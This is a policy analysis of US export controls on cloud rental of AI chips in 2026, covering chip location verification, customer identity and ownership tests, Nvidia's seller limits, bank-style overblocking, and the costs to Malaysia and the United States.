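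Resellers divide the information about customers' work among several companies. Suppose the Norwegian operator rents its 5,000 chips to an Irish company, which rents them out to thirty others. The operator can measure power and traffic, but it sees the mixed work of all thirty as that of one customer, and the measurements don't identify them. The Irish company knows its thirty customers, at least by name, but may have no access to the meters. The November rule covers access through such intermediaries. According to National Law Review, if a data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

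A provider can take its own readings when it checks a customer, but BIS would have to rely on readings from machines the provider controls if it wanted to check the provider. A provider that earns most of its revenue from one Chinese company has little reason to look for problems. Some researchers therefore prefer probes and meters that the inspector owns. Installing them in Malaysia or Norway would require access to the building and probably the host government's consent.

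### Why a chip's location doesn't show who uses it

Nvidia already collects many of these readings through Fleet Intelligence, optional software it announced in December 2025 for keeping data centers running well. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data on power, temperature, processor load, memory traffic and faults to a service Nvidia runs. The program can't change how the chips work, and Nvidia says it collects only machine data. The readings overlap heavily with those Rahman and Tajdari used, so someone could probably build a workload classifier from them, though Nvidia doesn't advertise the software for that purpose.

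The software can also check that a chip is genuine. The chip signs a report about itself with a built-in digital certificate, and Nvidia's service compares the report with the expected values. This works for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older H100s and H200s but can't verify them this way.

Chip location methods rely on how long messages take to travel. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, Nvidia's method uses the delay in communicating with the company's own servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the general approach, in which a trusted "landmark" server sends a signal and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a landmark in Singapore gets a reply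 within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. The chip could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, because a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since network congestion can also cause it.

Nvidia has been moving toward requiring the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enroll if they wanted official partner status, though it didn't automatically receive every customer's location data. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software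 covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, a small fraction of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that King counted as sold from 2022 through 2025.

Congress may make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on covered chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The bill does not prescribe a method. It would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips and the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves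 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to.

Regular location checks would help against smuggling. If Megaspeed did send chips from Southeast Asia to China, as US officials suspect, such checks might have exposed it early. But renting a chip doesn't move it. If ByteDance uses 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, the checks will correctly place all of them there. An audit could confirm how many chips the data center has, and so the most computing power it could rent out, but not how the operator divides the chips among its customers.

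Nvidia has been asking neoclouds for assurances that restricted companies won't use the neoclouds' chips remotely, according to a CNBC report cited in World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控*. How reliable these assurances are depends on how well the neoclouds know their customers.

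## Drawing the line by who the customer is

A provider can check who a customer is in advance more easily than what the customer will use the computing for, because it needs some information about its customers for billing and a customer's identity stays the same when it runs a different program. But a provider can decide whether a customer counts as Chinese by checking a list of names, the location of its headquarters or its ownership, and these methods often give different answers.

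### Lists, headquarters and owners

**A list of named parties** is the easiest test to apply. BIS has the Entity List and a separate list of military end users, and the Treasury Department has a list of Specially Designated Nationals, with whom Americans may do almost no business. Software can compare a new customer's name with all three in seconds. Officials need a reason to add each name, so the test doesn't affect the Shenzhen retailer or most other Chinese companies.

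A list misses every company that officials haven't noticed or haven't acted on. Suppose US officials have never heard of a firm in Chengdu that makes missile guidance parts. A provider that only checks lists will rent to it. Even known suspects can stay off a list for a long time. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't add it to the Entity List until November 2026.

Listed companies can also act through subsidiaries. BIS traditionally applied a listing only to the named company and to branches that were not legally distinct from it, according to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025). In September 2025 BIS extended its lists to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. Stakes are added together, so a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another is covered.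 BIS chose 50 percent to match the Treasury's long-standing practice and limit the extra work for businesses (Federal Register, 2025). BIS suspended the rule about six weeks later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended through January 10, 2027.

The Entity List also restricts cloud rentals less than its reputation suggests. A listing restricts deliveries of goods, software and technology, and under BIS's 2009 opinion a rental is none of these. Section 744.24 depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered, not on whether the customer is listed. So if Megaspeed has no Chinese parent, an operator could apparently still rent it a thousand H100s in Norway without needing a license under that section.

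**The headquarters test** covers the company and its ultimate parent. BIS adopted it in October 2023 to stop companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). If a Chinese carmaker's German unit rents 1,000 H100s in Norway to train driver-assistance software for European roads, the rental needs a license because the unit's ultimate parent is in China, even though the unit has German staff and sells cars to Germans. Volvo Cars is Swedish, but China's Geely has a large majority stake in it, so it would presumably count as a restricted-country company too.

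This test covers the missile supplier in Chengdu and everyone else there. Katten's list of affected countries also includes Haiti, Iraq and Lebanon, so a large hospital group in Beirut would face the same requirement.

Companies can sometimes escape the test by moving. Hong Kong counts as part of China for US export controls, as Morrison Foerster notes, but Singapore does not. Manus, an AI agent start-up, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. It may have had good commercial reasons, but a company trying to avoid the controls could make the same move.

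A test of **ownership or control** is meant to catch such moves. Suppose two founders leave Beijing and start an AI company in Singapore. Chinese venture funds own 40 percent of it, and no investor has a majority. The company passes the first two tests because it is not on any list, has its headquarters in Singapore and has no parent. It would also pass a 50 percent ownership test. But if one of the funds can appoint most of the board, the company may well be under Chinese control.

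Control is the hardest of these for a provider to check, because it may depend on voting rights in a private shareholders' agreement. It can also change without the provider noticing. If one fund raises its stake to 51 percent, it could become the start-up's parent while the login and credit card stay the same.

| Customer | Named on a list | Headquarters or ultimate parent in China | Owned or controlled from China |
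|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen retailer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese carmaker's German unit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore start-up with Chinese investors | No | No | Depends on the investors' rights |
| Unlisted missile supplier in Chengdu | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian smuggler that BIS has listed | Yes | No | No |

Checks on a customer's name, address and ownership won't catch a front company with a name on no restricted list, a Malaysian address, and a Malaysian owner who secretly takes orders from a supplier in Chengdu. To find it, a provider has to notice an inconsistency, such as a small trading firm having a budget for 2,000 AI chips.

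### What a chip seller has to ask

The November 2026 rule combines the headquarters test with a duty to investigate. Before the rule, BIS told exporters in its general guidance to take account of "red flags" (warning signs) and not to avoid learning inconvenient facts. If there were no red flags, they could generally rely on what a customer told them. Under the new section 744.24, a seller of advanced chips must make inquiries even if there are no red flags.

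Take the American manufacturer that wants to sell servers to a data center in Norway. Its inquiry has four parts.

1. **The manufacturer asks how the operator screens its customers.** It must be able to show BIS what it learned. According to a second National Law Review (2026) article, BIS expects sellers to keep records of the data center's checks.

2. **The checks must go beyond the customer's own address.** The manufacturer has to learn whether any of the data center's customers are "subject to direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country, as Holland & Knight quote the rule. BIS says it wants to prevent companies from avoiding the control through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs," according to National Law Review. Megaspeed, itself a spinoff of a Chinese company, is the obvious example.

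3. **If the operator doesn't answer, BIS presumes the worst.** Unless the manufacturer can resolve this red flag before shipping, it presumptively has "knowledge" of the prohibited use and needs a license.

4. **The inquiry continues to the customers' own clients.** Because BIS reads "for" so broadly, the manufacturer also has to consider whether permitted customers train or provide models for restricted-country companies.

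The second part leaves it unclear whether control from a restricted country is enough to require a license. The license requirement covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country, but the inquiry also covers ownership and control. Holland & Knight thinks BIS is reading "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day goes further and describes the requirement as covering companies "owned or controlled by" individuals or entities in those countries. On that reading, the Singapore start-up needs a license if a Chinese fund controls it. On a literal reading, the manufacturer has to find out about the fund but may then be free to ship without a license.

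The quoted words also give no minimum stake. In 2025 two Chinese investors together held nearly a fifth of Mercedes-Benz, and almost any large listed company has some shareholders in China. BIS can't sensibly have meant that renting chips to Mercedes counts as renting them to China, but an operator filling in the manufacturer's questionnaire still has to decide whether to answer yes. A minimum stake of, say, 25 or 50 percent and a definition of control would remove most of the doubt.

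The presumption in the third part is a strong measure because it applies even to an operator that is "unable" to answer. The operator's contracts may forbid it to name its customers, or it may rent to a reseller that won't name its own. The presumption is still reasonable from BIS's point of view, because if an operator could avoid it by not answering, every operator with a large Chinese customer would have a reason to stay silent, and the manufacturer would have a reason not to press it for an answer.

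The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption, sometimes just by calculating the site's total capacity. If the Norwegian site will have no more than 500 H100s and isn't linked to any other, its total capacity is about 7.9 million TPP, so it couldn't exceed the limit even if every customer were Chinese. For a larger site, the manufacturer might accept an auditor's confirmation that restricted customers stay below the limit, without seeing their names. BIS would have to say whether that is enough.

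The fourth part adds the most work. The Norwegian operator may know that its customer is a French AI company, but not that the French company has a client in Shanghai. Katten advises data centers to get written statements from customers about how they will use the chips, including for training. It also recommends contracts that ban restricted use and resale, and that let the operator audit customers and cut them off. These clauses let the operator act on a breach but do little to help it discover one, since a customer willing to lie about its clients will presumably sign them.

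This part is especially awkward to apply to published models. Suppose the French company trains a model in Norway and publishes the weights, and a Chinese company downloads them. In ordinary language, the French company has provided a model to a Chinese company. But the same rule abolished the export control on model weights, and even that control had excluded published ones. It would be strange if BIS had quietly replaced that control with a broader one on the data centers where open models are trained. A sensible reading would require some arrangement between the developer and a particular restricted company.

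The manufacturer must notify the operator in writing about later changes of use and, in the same notice, instruct it to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. After shipment, the operator must repeat the checks as its customers change.

Even a seller who breaks these rules unknowingly may lose customers if BIS decides to require a license to supply them. WilmerHale reports that BIS gave itself the power to tell individual companies that they need a license to send specified items to particular people or places. In effect, BIS can keep a private list. This lets the agency act quickly on intelligence it doesn't want to publish, but other sellers don't learn who the suspects are.

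### Customer checks as a condition of a license

BIS had already required similar checks in January 2026, when it opened the way for H200 sales to China. Every buyer there would fail the headquarters test, so BIS relied on lists and prohibited uses to separate acceptable Chinese users from unacceptable ones.

According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the applicant had to certify that the chips were not for military or military-intelligence users, companies on the Entity List or certain sanctioned parties, and that none of these would get remote access to the chips. This closed the gap that lets a company on the Entity List rent chips it can't buy, at least for these chips. The buyer's own customer checks had to be "rigorous", and the applicant had to describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

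The application also had to list remote users who were in, or had an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. This list is short for a manufacturer that buys H200s for its own engineers, but for a Chinese cloud company it would include nearly every customer that used the chips. A cloud company also gains and loses customers every day, so a list that was complete when the exporter applied might be out of date before the chips arrived.

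Buyers that rented out the chips also had to keep prohibited parties from having direct or indirect remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. A company could try to enforce this by screening its users if it keeps its model private, but not if it publishes the weights, because an unlisted student can download the model and pass it to a listed institute. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models, so either they would have to stop or BIS would have to interpret the condition loosely. Because Nvidia's H200 shipments to China are halted, there is very little experience of how the conditions work.

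Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has written many of the AI Diffusion Rule's customer checks into individual licenses and agreements with particular countries. For example, the administration said that licenses for certain Middle Eastern countries would come with "rigorous security and reporting requirements." This lets officials fit the terms to each buyer, but other companies can't easily learn from terms they haven't seen.

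### Nvidia's own limit

Chip sellers can also refuse customers that the law would let them supply. Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarized in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* (2026). An earlier account, Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026), described the threshold as 51 percent of revenue from outside China.

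The two accounts of Nvidia's test can give different results for the same operator. Suppose an operator rents 600 H100s to Chinese companies at $2 an hour each and 400 B300s to Europeans at $5 an hour each. Chinese companies then use 60 percent of its chips but provide only 37.5 percent of its revenue. Their share is about 31 percent in TPP, the measure BIS uses. The operator would fail Nvidia's test if it counts chips but pass if it counts revenue.

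Nvidia's limit resembles the 50 percent test that BIS reads into its 2023 control, but BIS's test, as law firms quote it, applies to a single main user. Thirty Chinese start-ups that each rent 2 percent of a data center would together exceed Nvidia's limit, though none is the main user. Like any percentage limit, Nvidia's is also harder on small providers, which could lose their supplier over a few hundred chips.

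Some companies that sell Nvidia's chips have gone further. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports, based on two people cited by CNBC, that after the November rule took effect, these sellers told neoclouds they wouldn't supply chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies. Such a condition would rule out the retailer's eight H100s as well as ByteDance's 36,000 B200s, so BIS's limit of 12 million TPP would not protect small Chinese customers in practice.

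A seller has an understandable reason to impose a complete ban, which requires only one promise from the operator. To apply BIS's limit, the seller would have to know how much each restricted customer rents, whether sites are linked and whether the use is exempt. But a ban still depends on someone identifying the Chinese customers, and it gives those customers more reason to hide who they are.

### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

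In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a much broader identity rule for American providers of infrastructure as a service. It was responding to a different problem, which was that foreign hackers had been renting cheap servers inside the United States, where their traffic looked domestic, and dropping them before investigators could identify the renters.

In Executive Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train powerful AI models. The law firm Benesch explains that the department's proposal combined the two, requiring a customer identification program for users and reports on training when a model might help with malicious cyber activity.

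The definition of infrastructure as a service came from the 2021 order and covered products that provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and let the customer run software that the provider hasn't chosen in advance. It included free trials, virtual machines and whole servers. It excluded chatbots and payroll services, because their customers can't install their own programs. On a strict reading, it also excluded plain file storage. But customers usually buy storage and virtual machines through the same account, so the checks would have covered most storage customers in practice.

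A provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. For a company, it would also have had to identify the beneficial owners, the individuals who exercised substantial control or held at least a 25 percent stake. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed similar identification programs. Commerce could also have ordered providers to restrict or close the accounts of particular foreigners, or of customers in countries where abuse was common. A provider with a good program for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

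The requirement had no minimum size, so the Shenzhen retailer would have had to identify itself and its owners to rent a single small web server. This makes sense for preventing hacking, because an attacker may need only one cheap machine, but it is mostly wasted effort for AI. If a provider had a million foreign accounts and spent ten minutes on each, the first round of checks would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people. The provider would also have had to ask its American customers enough to establish that they were American.

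Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that the proposal would put American providers at a disadvantage, since foreign customers could avoid the paperwork by choosing a foreign provider. They also argued that serious criminals would use stolen identities, leaving honest customers to bear most of the burden. Critics concerned about privacy disliked the amount of personal data providers would have to hold, and feared for people with good reasons to host a website anonymously. For hackers, the objection about stolen identities is probably the strongest of these, but it is weaker for large AI developers, because someone using a stolen identity would struggle to explain a bill for tens of millions of dollars.

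The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back, which removed the basis for the AI training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finalize the identity-check requirements, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

### Checking only large customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrowed the idea from banking, where institutions must verify their clients and report suspicious ones. The government would work with the industry to set a threshold of computing power high enough to exclude customers who weren't developing frontier AI. Providers would check customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials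 would adjust the threshold as the technology changed.

Egan and Heim saw this as a way to make export controls more precise. A government that controls only chip sales has to decide in advance who may own a chip. If it can oversee rentals, it can allow a customer a certain amount of computing power and can suspend access later. They also wanted the checks to warn officials of sudden advances in AI, whether or not the customer was Chinese.

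Later versions set the threshold very high. Executive Order 14110 initially required training reports for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. California's legislature used the same figures in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have made the operators of such clusters identify customers who planned to use enough computing power to train a very large model, and ask about their business purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,000 H100s, counting their faster 8-bit arithmetic, or some 67 times the limit in the November rule. These checks would have affected almost no ordinary customers, but they would also have missed most of the Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

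Customers may also split their orders to avoid a threshold. Bank customers sometimes do this with cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 that triggers a report, and US law makes the splitting itself a crime. In the cloud, a developer could set up several companies and rent a little less than the threshold through each. If the provider doesn't check customers below the threshold, it may not discover that the companies have the same owner.

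The best remedy is to check who owns a customer well before the customer needs a license. Suppose providers had to establish the ownership of any customer renting more than 75 H100s, a tenth of the November limit. A developer that wanted 1,000 H100s without being checked would need to rent them through 14 companies, probably with separate bank accounts so that providers didn't link them. The retailer could still rent its eight chips without disclosing its owners.

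Small customers could still be compared automatically with the government's lists, since that costs almost nothing. This would find parties already on the lists, but it would miss the missile supplier in Chengdu if it rented only eight chips. The November rule makes it difficult to limit small customers to this check, because sellers have to ask about the ownership of "any" customer of a foreign data center. The rule also requires no such questions about customers of data centers in Virginia, where large customers would be at least as easy to check.

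## What restrictions cost and where customers go instead

A provider that has to find out who owns each of its customers has an easier option, which is to turn away anyone whose answer might be awkward. Opponents of cloud controls have built an argument on this. Applied to the November 2026 rule, it has four steps:

1. The rule is unclear, and mistakes are expensive.
2. Providers therefore refuse some customers they could lawfully serve, a problem called overblocking.
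3. Those customers move to Chinese clouds, or to others outside American control.
4. The United States loses revenue, influence over the technology other countries use, and sight of what foreign customers run.

The first two steps are convincing for AI chips but much less convincing for storage and websites. The third fails for most large AI projects in 2026, because Chinese clouds don't have enough chips to spare. The fourth is the hardest to judge, and much of the cost may fall on Malaysia instead.

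### Why refusing can be cheaper than checking

Law firms disagree about whose chips count toward the limit and whether Chinese control alone makes a customer restricted. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says BIS left open important questions about which existing rentals get the 90 days to obtain a license. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators that the rule was already in force, but his ministry had issued no official notice because it was still asking Washington for clarification, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

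What a provider does about the doubt depends on what the customer is worth. At $2 an hour per chip, the Shenzhen retailer's two-week rental of eight H100s brings in

8 × 336 × $2 = $5,376

A day of legal work could use that up, and the civil penalty for a single export violation can exceed $370,000. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s, at $4 an hour each, would bring in about $1.3 billion a year, so its provider has good reason to hire a lawyer and apply for a license. The doubt therefore harms small customers most, even though a limit of 12 million TPP should not affect them.

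### How often banks turn away lawful customers

Banks have had to choose between checking risky customers one by one and dropping whole groups of them for much longer than cloud providers have. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 and BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in 2014 to settle American cases over money laundering and sanctions. Many banks then dropped whole groups of customers, a practice bankers call de-risking.

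In a 2015 World Bank survey, three-quarters of large international banks said they had cut back the accounts they hold for foreign banks, which those banks need to make payments abroad. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of banks active in this business fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. In 2018 GAO estimated that nearly 80 percent of banks near the US border with Mexico limited or refused accounts for types of customers they considered a high money-laundering risk.

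These figures overstate overblocking, because some of the lost customers were laundering money and others weren't profitable. A 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network is more useful because it covered American charities working abroad, nearly all of them presumably lawful customers. Two-thirds reported trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers affected 37 percent, and account closures only about 6 percent. If cloud providers behave similarly, harmless customers will face questions and delays far more often than refusals, though a month's delay is as bad as a refusal for somebody who needs AI chips for two weeks.

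Slack's enforcement of sanctions on Iran is a much closer parallel to cloud restrictions. In December 2018 the messaging company closed the accounts of people in Canada and other countries, apparently because they had once logged in while visiting Iran. Slack apologized and restored many of the accounts. There is no reliable count of such mistakes, but this one shows how an automatic location check can catch people the sanctions don't cover.

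The evidence from Russia is more mixed. The economists Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani found that fewer than 9 percent of EU and G7 companies with Russian subsidiaries had divested at least one by late November 2022, despite sanctions and strong public pressure to leave. This fits the pattern in banking, where companies leave quickly when they have little to lose, because a subsidiary is harder to give up than a customer's account.

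### Refusals since November

Some overblocking of AI chips has already begun. CNBC reported that some sellers of Nvidia's chips won't supply a cloud company if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms. Nvidia also warned chip buyers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose them to legal risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, even though the Senate had not passed the bill.

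Storage and web hosting look much safer. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that the risks were concentrated in data centers full of controlled AI chips, particularly those with Chinese customers, and not in conventional cloud services. Malaysia's planned disclosure law will cover only the graphics processors that fall under US controls. The November rule gives an operator that rents out ordinary servers no reason to refuse the retailer's website, since BIS doesn't count those servers.

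The Malaysian government has gone further with the seven companies that the United States put on its Entity List in November. The listing restricts only deliveries, but *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry had operators notified not to host these companies, lease them space or serve them. Read literally, that includes providing a storage account. The listed companies are not typical customers, but the notice shows how a narrow American restriction can widen as other governments pass it on.

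### Where a refused customer can go

A customer that a Norwegian operator refuses can't get around the rule by choosing a German or Malaysian one, because the control stays with the chip. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on identity checks, by contrast, covered only American providers. Under the November rule, a customer might even move to an American provider, since section 744.24 doesn't apply to data centers in Virginia. It is unclear whether that provider would take a large Chinese customer after Oracle's cancelled lease with Tencent.

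For ordinary services, Chinese clouds are a realistic alternative. The research firm Gartner put Alibaba's share of worldwide infrastructure-as-a-service revenue at 7.9 percent in 2023 and Huawei's at 4.3 percent, compared with about 70 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Google together. Alibaba and Huawei earn most of that revenue in China, so their share elsewhere is considerably smaller, but they are expanding. Alibaba opened its third data center in Malaysia in July 2025. If an American provider closed the Shenzhen retailer's account, the retailer could move its website to Alibaba's servers within days. The United States would lose the business without becoming more secure, because the website never needed a controlled chip.

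Companies that want AI chips have a harder time finding another cloud provider. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are themselves from a restricted country, so their foreign data centers can't receive new American AI chips without a license. They can offer only the chips they already have or Chinese ones.

Chinese chips are in short supply. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026. If that chip is the Ascend 950, which has about half the published speed of an H100 with 8-bit numbers, the year's output would equal roughly 380,000 H100s. By most estimates, Chinese companies were already renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad and still complaining of shortages. Huawei could sell its whole output several times over in China, which would leave no chips to spare for foreign customers such as a hospital in Jakarta.

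Foreign buyers also have legal reasons to be cautious about Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using them risked breaking US export controls, because producing them had probably required a US license. The same month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a local company would install 3,000 of the chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

The shortage does less to prevent the loss of small customers. A shop that only wants a chatbot can pay to use Alibaba's Qwen model, or download it and run it on a modest server, without renting a cluster. Weaker chips are also more useful for running models than for training the largest ones. Both American restrictions and Chinese policy contribute to the shift. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told the country's large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the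 Chinese market.

### A license requirement for five countries

The November rule also affects companies with no Chinese customers. BIS now requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries, whatever their use. BIS believes these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Four of them had become top-ten importers of AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

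BIS considers each application case by case. According to Greenberg Traurig, it weighs how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, so a Malaysian buyer's chances depend partly on things it can't control. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Law firms mention no minimum quantity below which an order is exempt from licensing. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, which the industry opposed, had a yearly allowance for small orders. A Thai university that wants eight H100s for medical research now apparently has to apply for a license, while a Chinese company can rent the same chips in Norway without one.

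Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Amazon can therefore bring AI chips into Malaysia without a license, while YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate that runs Nvidia chips in Johor, needs BIS's approval. The exemption covers only this requirement, so Amazon would still need a license under section 744.24 to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies there.

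This is nearly the opposite of what the four-step argument predicts for American cloud companies. A Malaysian bank that needs AI chips quickly now has a reason to rent from Amazon or Microsoft instead of a local provider. It is less clear how long this advantage will last. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has commented on restricting data centers that American companies run abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

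### The United Arab Emirates

Law firms' descriptions of the rules for the United Arab Emirates seem to conflict. Holland & Knight lists a "new license requirement" for advanced chips going there, with an exception for approved recipients. Greenberg Traurig writes that an earlier rule gives the country its own, favorable treatment.

That earlier rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), explains most of the difference. Before July 2026 the UAE was in Country Group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and chips going there needed a license for that reason. On July 10 BIS moved it to a group for close partners, but wrote that it would "continue enforcing the license requirement" for advanced chips except where every recipient and user was on an approved list. That requirement was then part of the Diffusion Rule's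 worldwide requirement, which BIS was enforcing only for certain places. When BIS abolished the worldwide requirement in November, it presumably had to state the UAE's requirement separately. Holland & Knight are therefore describing a new provision for an older obligation.

The approved list includes UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies. It also covers eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and its cloud business Core42, are approved until April 6, 2027, by which time they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again.

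The table shows who needs a license to receive advanced AI chips, before counting any rentals to restricted companies.

| Recipient | Malaysia | UAE | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No, but the supplier reports monthly | No | No |
| Local private company | Yes | Yes, unless BIS has approved it | No |
| Local government agency | Yes | No | No |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

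The Emirati military can therefore receive these chips more easily than a Malaysian ministry can. BIS justified this by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its work on export controls, though the country's large investments in America probably helped. Approval doesn't override the controls on uses and users, which since November include section 744.24. If G42 wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it still has to apply for a license.

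### How governments and companies responded

Malaysia chose to cooperate. Johari said on November 18 that the government would notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). A week later Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, promised that "we will comply" and stressed that data centers were "not just for AI" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Singapore is investigating Megaspeed alongside American authorities.

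These governments have good reason to avoid a dispute with the United States. BIS has said it will watch for foreign governments that tolerate evasion, and Greenberg Traurig lists import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a worse export-control status among the possible consequences. The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, at about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion from China.

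The companies most affected objected far less than they had in January 2025, when the Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, predicted then that it would go down as one of the most destructive rules ever to hit the American technology industry, and Nvidia also attacked it publicly. In November 2026 Nvidia tightened its own customer rules and set up a committee to oversee export compliance and national security policy. After the Megaspeed scandal, it was in a weak position to complain. The biggest American cloud companies also had less reason to object, because the five-country requirement mostly burdens their competitors.

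### What Malaysia could lose

Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly US$30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all investment it approved. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding.

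A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project was gloomier, saying that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But he also said that operators had signed up for more electricity than they needed, to lock in the price, and had reserved half of it for Chinese clients. Some of that capacity might never have been built, whatever the rules. Malaysia's 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, enough to run nearly 17 million H100s. That is close to the total computing power of all the AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, so much of it must have been only planned or hoped for.

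CIMB, a Malaysian bank, thinks Malaysia has the most to lose in the region. In its worst case, data centers are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity now under construction is postponed. This would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, a loss of just under US$1 billion. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so the loss would hurt Johor but would not cause a national crisis.

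### What the United States could lose

For American companies, the main loss would be chip sales. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia gives a rough price. Its hardware was worth about $2.5 billion and had the computing power of about 82,000 H100s, or $30,500 for each H100-equivalent. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power that Chinese companies use remotely to grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. At the same price, the extra hardware would cost

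1.8 million × $30,500 ≈ $55 billion

That is about a quarter of Nvidia's roughly $216 billion revenue in the year to January 2026. The real loss should be much smaller because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, BIS may license some of the rentals, and recommender systems are exempt.

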